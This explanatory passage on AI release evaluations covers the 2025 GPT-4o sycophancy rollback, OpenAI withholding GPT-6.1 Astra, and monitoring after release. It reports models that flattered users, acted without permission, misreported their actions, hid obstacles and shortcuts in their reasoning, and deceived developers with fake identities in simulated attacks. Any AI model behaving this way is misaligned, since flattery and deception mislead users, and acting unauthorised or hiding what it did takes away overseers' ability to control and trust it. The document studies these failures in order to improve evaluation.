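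The company could also put a separate filter in front of the model. If the filter stopped 70% of the harmful answers, the rate would fall from 5% to 1.5%. The product would then pass, but the model alone would still fail, so the team should report both figures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of biological risks, describes a similar gap. Variants with OpenAI's full production safeguards refused every request in a test about evading screening, but an early variant rarely refused when OpenAI switched off the filters around it. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters.

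### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A scorecard can only include failures that someone thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI already trained on several reward signals, and it believes the combined changes weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

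A small invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the click reward scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and the clicks have 30%, the honest answer's lead is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

Training now favours flattery, although the main reward still favours honesty and has more than twice the weight.

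In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suggests a more specific mechanism, in which OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and GPT-4o over-optimised against it. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and it called its own explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways. Automated "offline" evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experts talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. Safety evaluations focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of people on the old model.

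The offline results were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

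| Step | Measure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward | It could favour agreeable answers and weakened the main reward's influence |
| Offline evaluation | Ability, chat and personality tests | They were too narrow to detect sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Hands-on conversations | Some testers noticed a problem, but OpenAI gave their view too little weight |
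| Safety evaluation | Mostly tests of malicious use | It included no release test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Clicks, preferences and usage | It measured whether people liked the model, which flattery can increase |

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both used clicks. If flattering responses get more clicks during training, they will also get more in the test.

Testing each change separately was another weakness. OpenAI reported that each had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The combined model therefore needs its own full evaluation. If three changes each raise the rate of agreeing with false beliefs by 2 points, and each test has a margin of error of 3 points, the team might find nothing wrong with any of them and still release a model that is 6 points worse.

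The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the old version of the model. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI said it would change

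OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, adjust its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let users choose between several default personalities. The fuller account, a few days later, announced changes to the release process:

- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even when the only evidence is a rough measurement or testers' judgment.
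- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- Expert testing counts for more in the final decision.
- OpenAI will improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, including tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

A sycophancy bar would address the known fault, while the promise to act on testers' judgment is meant for faults that nobody has measured yet. That promise is harder to keep because, as Lambert notes, models often feel odd and it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. If any tester's discomfort could block a release, few models would be released.

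A team can turn the discomfort into evidence with a quick blind test. It could ask ten testers to hold similar conversations with both versions and say which one feels off. If they were guessing, eight or more would pick the new version only about 5% of the time. The testers' examples can become the first items in a proper test. Lambert's broader criticism is that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it added matching evaluations. A sensible remedy is to add a test for the likely side effect of each new reward, such as flattery when the reward is based on clicks.

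### Release decisions since 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already sets minimum bars for the most dangerous abilities. Under it, the company doesn't deploy a model whose abilities reach a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

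In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results on alignment tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, however, it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A weighted average of the model's results could have favoured release, because it had improved at the tasks that customers pay for.

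Both faults were regressions from the previous model, but that model was not necessarily a safe standard. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already public. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. It often seemed to recognise the simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. A rule that only compared each model with its predecessor would have allowed the same level of misconduct in the next release.

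OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", the failure to tell a user about an obstacle. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, with extra instructions for Codex, despite worse results on two tests for it. A regression in honesty therefore does not automatically block a release at OpenAI. The decision also depends on the severity of the regression and the available remedies, which leaves room for judgment.

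The next day, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to public use. The company said requiring stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A model and its safeguards must pass one review before employees use the model outside the research environment, and another before public release. The tests before internal use include replays of earlier coding sessions, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Before public release, OpenAI also examines the alerts its monitors raised while employees used the model. Those alerts come from real work, so they can reveal problems that the prepared tests missed.

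Anthropic acknowledges in its release notes for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that no set of evaluations reliably catches every possible failure, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, a Chinese news report (吕, 2026). Anthropic therefore adds outside evaluations and protections that operate while people use the model. For example, a release test could miss a failure like Google's, in which an accidental penalty on written reasoning led a model to hide more of its shortcuts.

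Jackson credits OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone. Withholding a model costs money and may send customers to a competitor, so a company that behaves well once may not do so next time. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. In November, OpenAI began giving outside groups more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their involvement makes it harder for the company to overlook bad results, but under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to accept the recommended safeguards.

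A smaller company can copy part of this arrangement. Someone who did not train the model should approve any exception to a bar, and the written record should include the failed result and the reason for the exception.

### What to watch after release

Some faults are too rare for a test of practical size to catch reliably. If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a trial of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no examples. A product with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 examples daily. The company should therefore release the model in stages and keep the previous version ready.

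It should also keep a random group of users on the old model for about a month, to compare delayed outcomes such as rework. Comparing this month with last month would mix the model's effects with changes in the users and their tasks.

Complaints can reveal problems nobody anticipated. The company should sort them by cause and severity, and track the rate per 10,000 conversations rather than the total, because the total grows with the number of users. The company also needs a separate way for people outside the conversation, such as victims of a scam message, to report harm, because they have no feedback button.

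A fixed reference test helps locate a problem. Each week, the team sends the live product the same prompts, which it keeps out of training, and grades the answers the same way. If the score falls while the model's weights stay the same, the likely causes are the system prompt, the memory feature or other software around the model. OpenAI found that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy, so the test should include accounts with and without stored memories. If complaints rise while the reference score stays flat, users may have started asking for different things or raised their standards.

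Short-term approval and return visits are weak evidence that a model serves its users. Users usually click before they know whether the advice worked. A user may come back three times to fix a wrong tax calculation but have no reason to return after a correct one. People may also come back because the model flatters them, as the live-chat experiment on sycophancy suggested. OpenAI's plan to measure long-term satisfaction improves on counting clicks, but a user can stay satisfied for months with a model that always takes their side.

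The team should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the model. The invented company could roll back the model if harmful compliance exceeds 3% on two weekly tests in a row, or if there is a single confirmed case of the model giving serious help with a weapon.

Monitoring can also find patterns that don't show up in any single conversation. After a release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search across accounts for misuse and for misconduct by the model, according to 日本時事新聞. For example, a request that looks innocent in one account may look suspicious when ten linked accounts have each asked for one part of the same plan.

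### Why user feedback should stay

Ignoring clicks altogether because of the GPT-4o episode would discard information that raters and AI judges lack, since users sometimes learn whether the answer worked. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the faulty update within two days, after its prepared tests had missed the problem.

A thumbs-down is probably more useful feedback than a thumbs-up. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lambert likewise thinks people click it in frustration, and suspects that thumbs-up clicks partly reward answers designed to keep people engaged.

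Feedback can improve a model without serving directly as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a hallucination test on cases that users had flagged, which developers can repeat on later models.

A company can do the same on a small scale. Suppose it reviews 200 thumbs-down answers and finds 90 factual errors, 50 ignored instructions, 20 unclear cases and 40 correct answers that contradicted the user. The errors and ignored instructions give it 140 new test items. Training the model to avoid all 200 answers would also teach it to withhold the 40 correct ones, so the company should add those to its sycophancy test and check that the next model still gives them.
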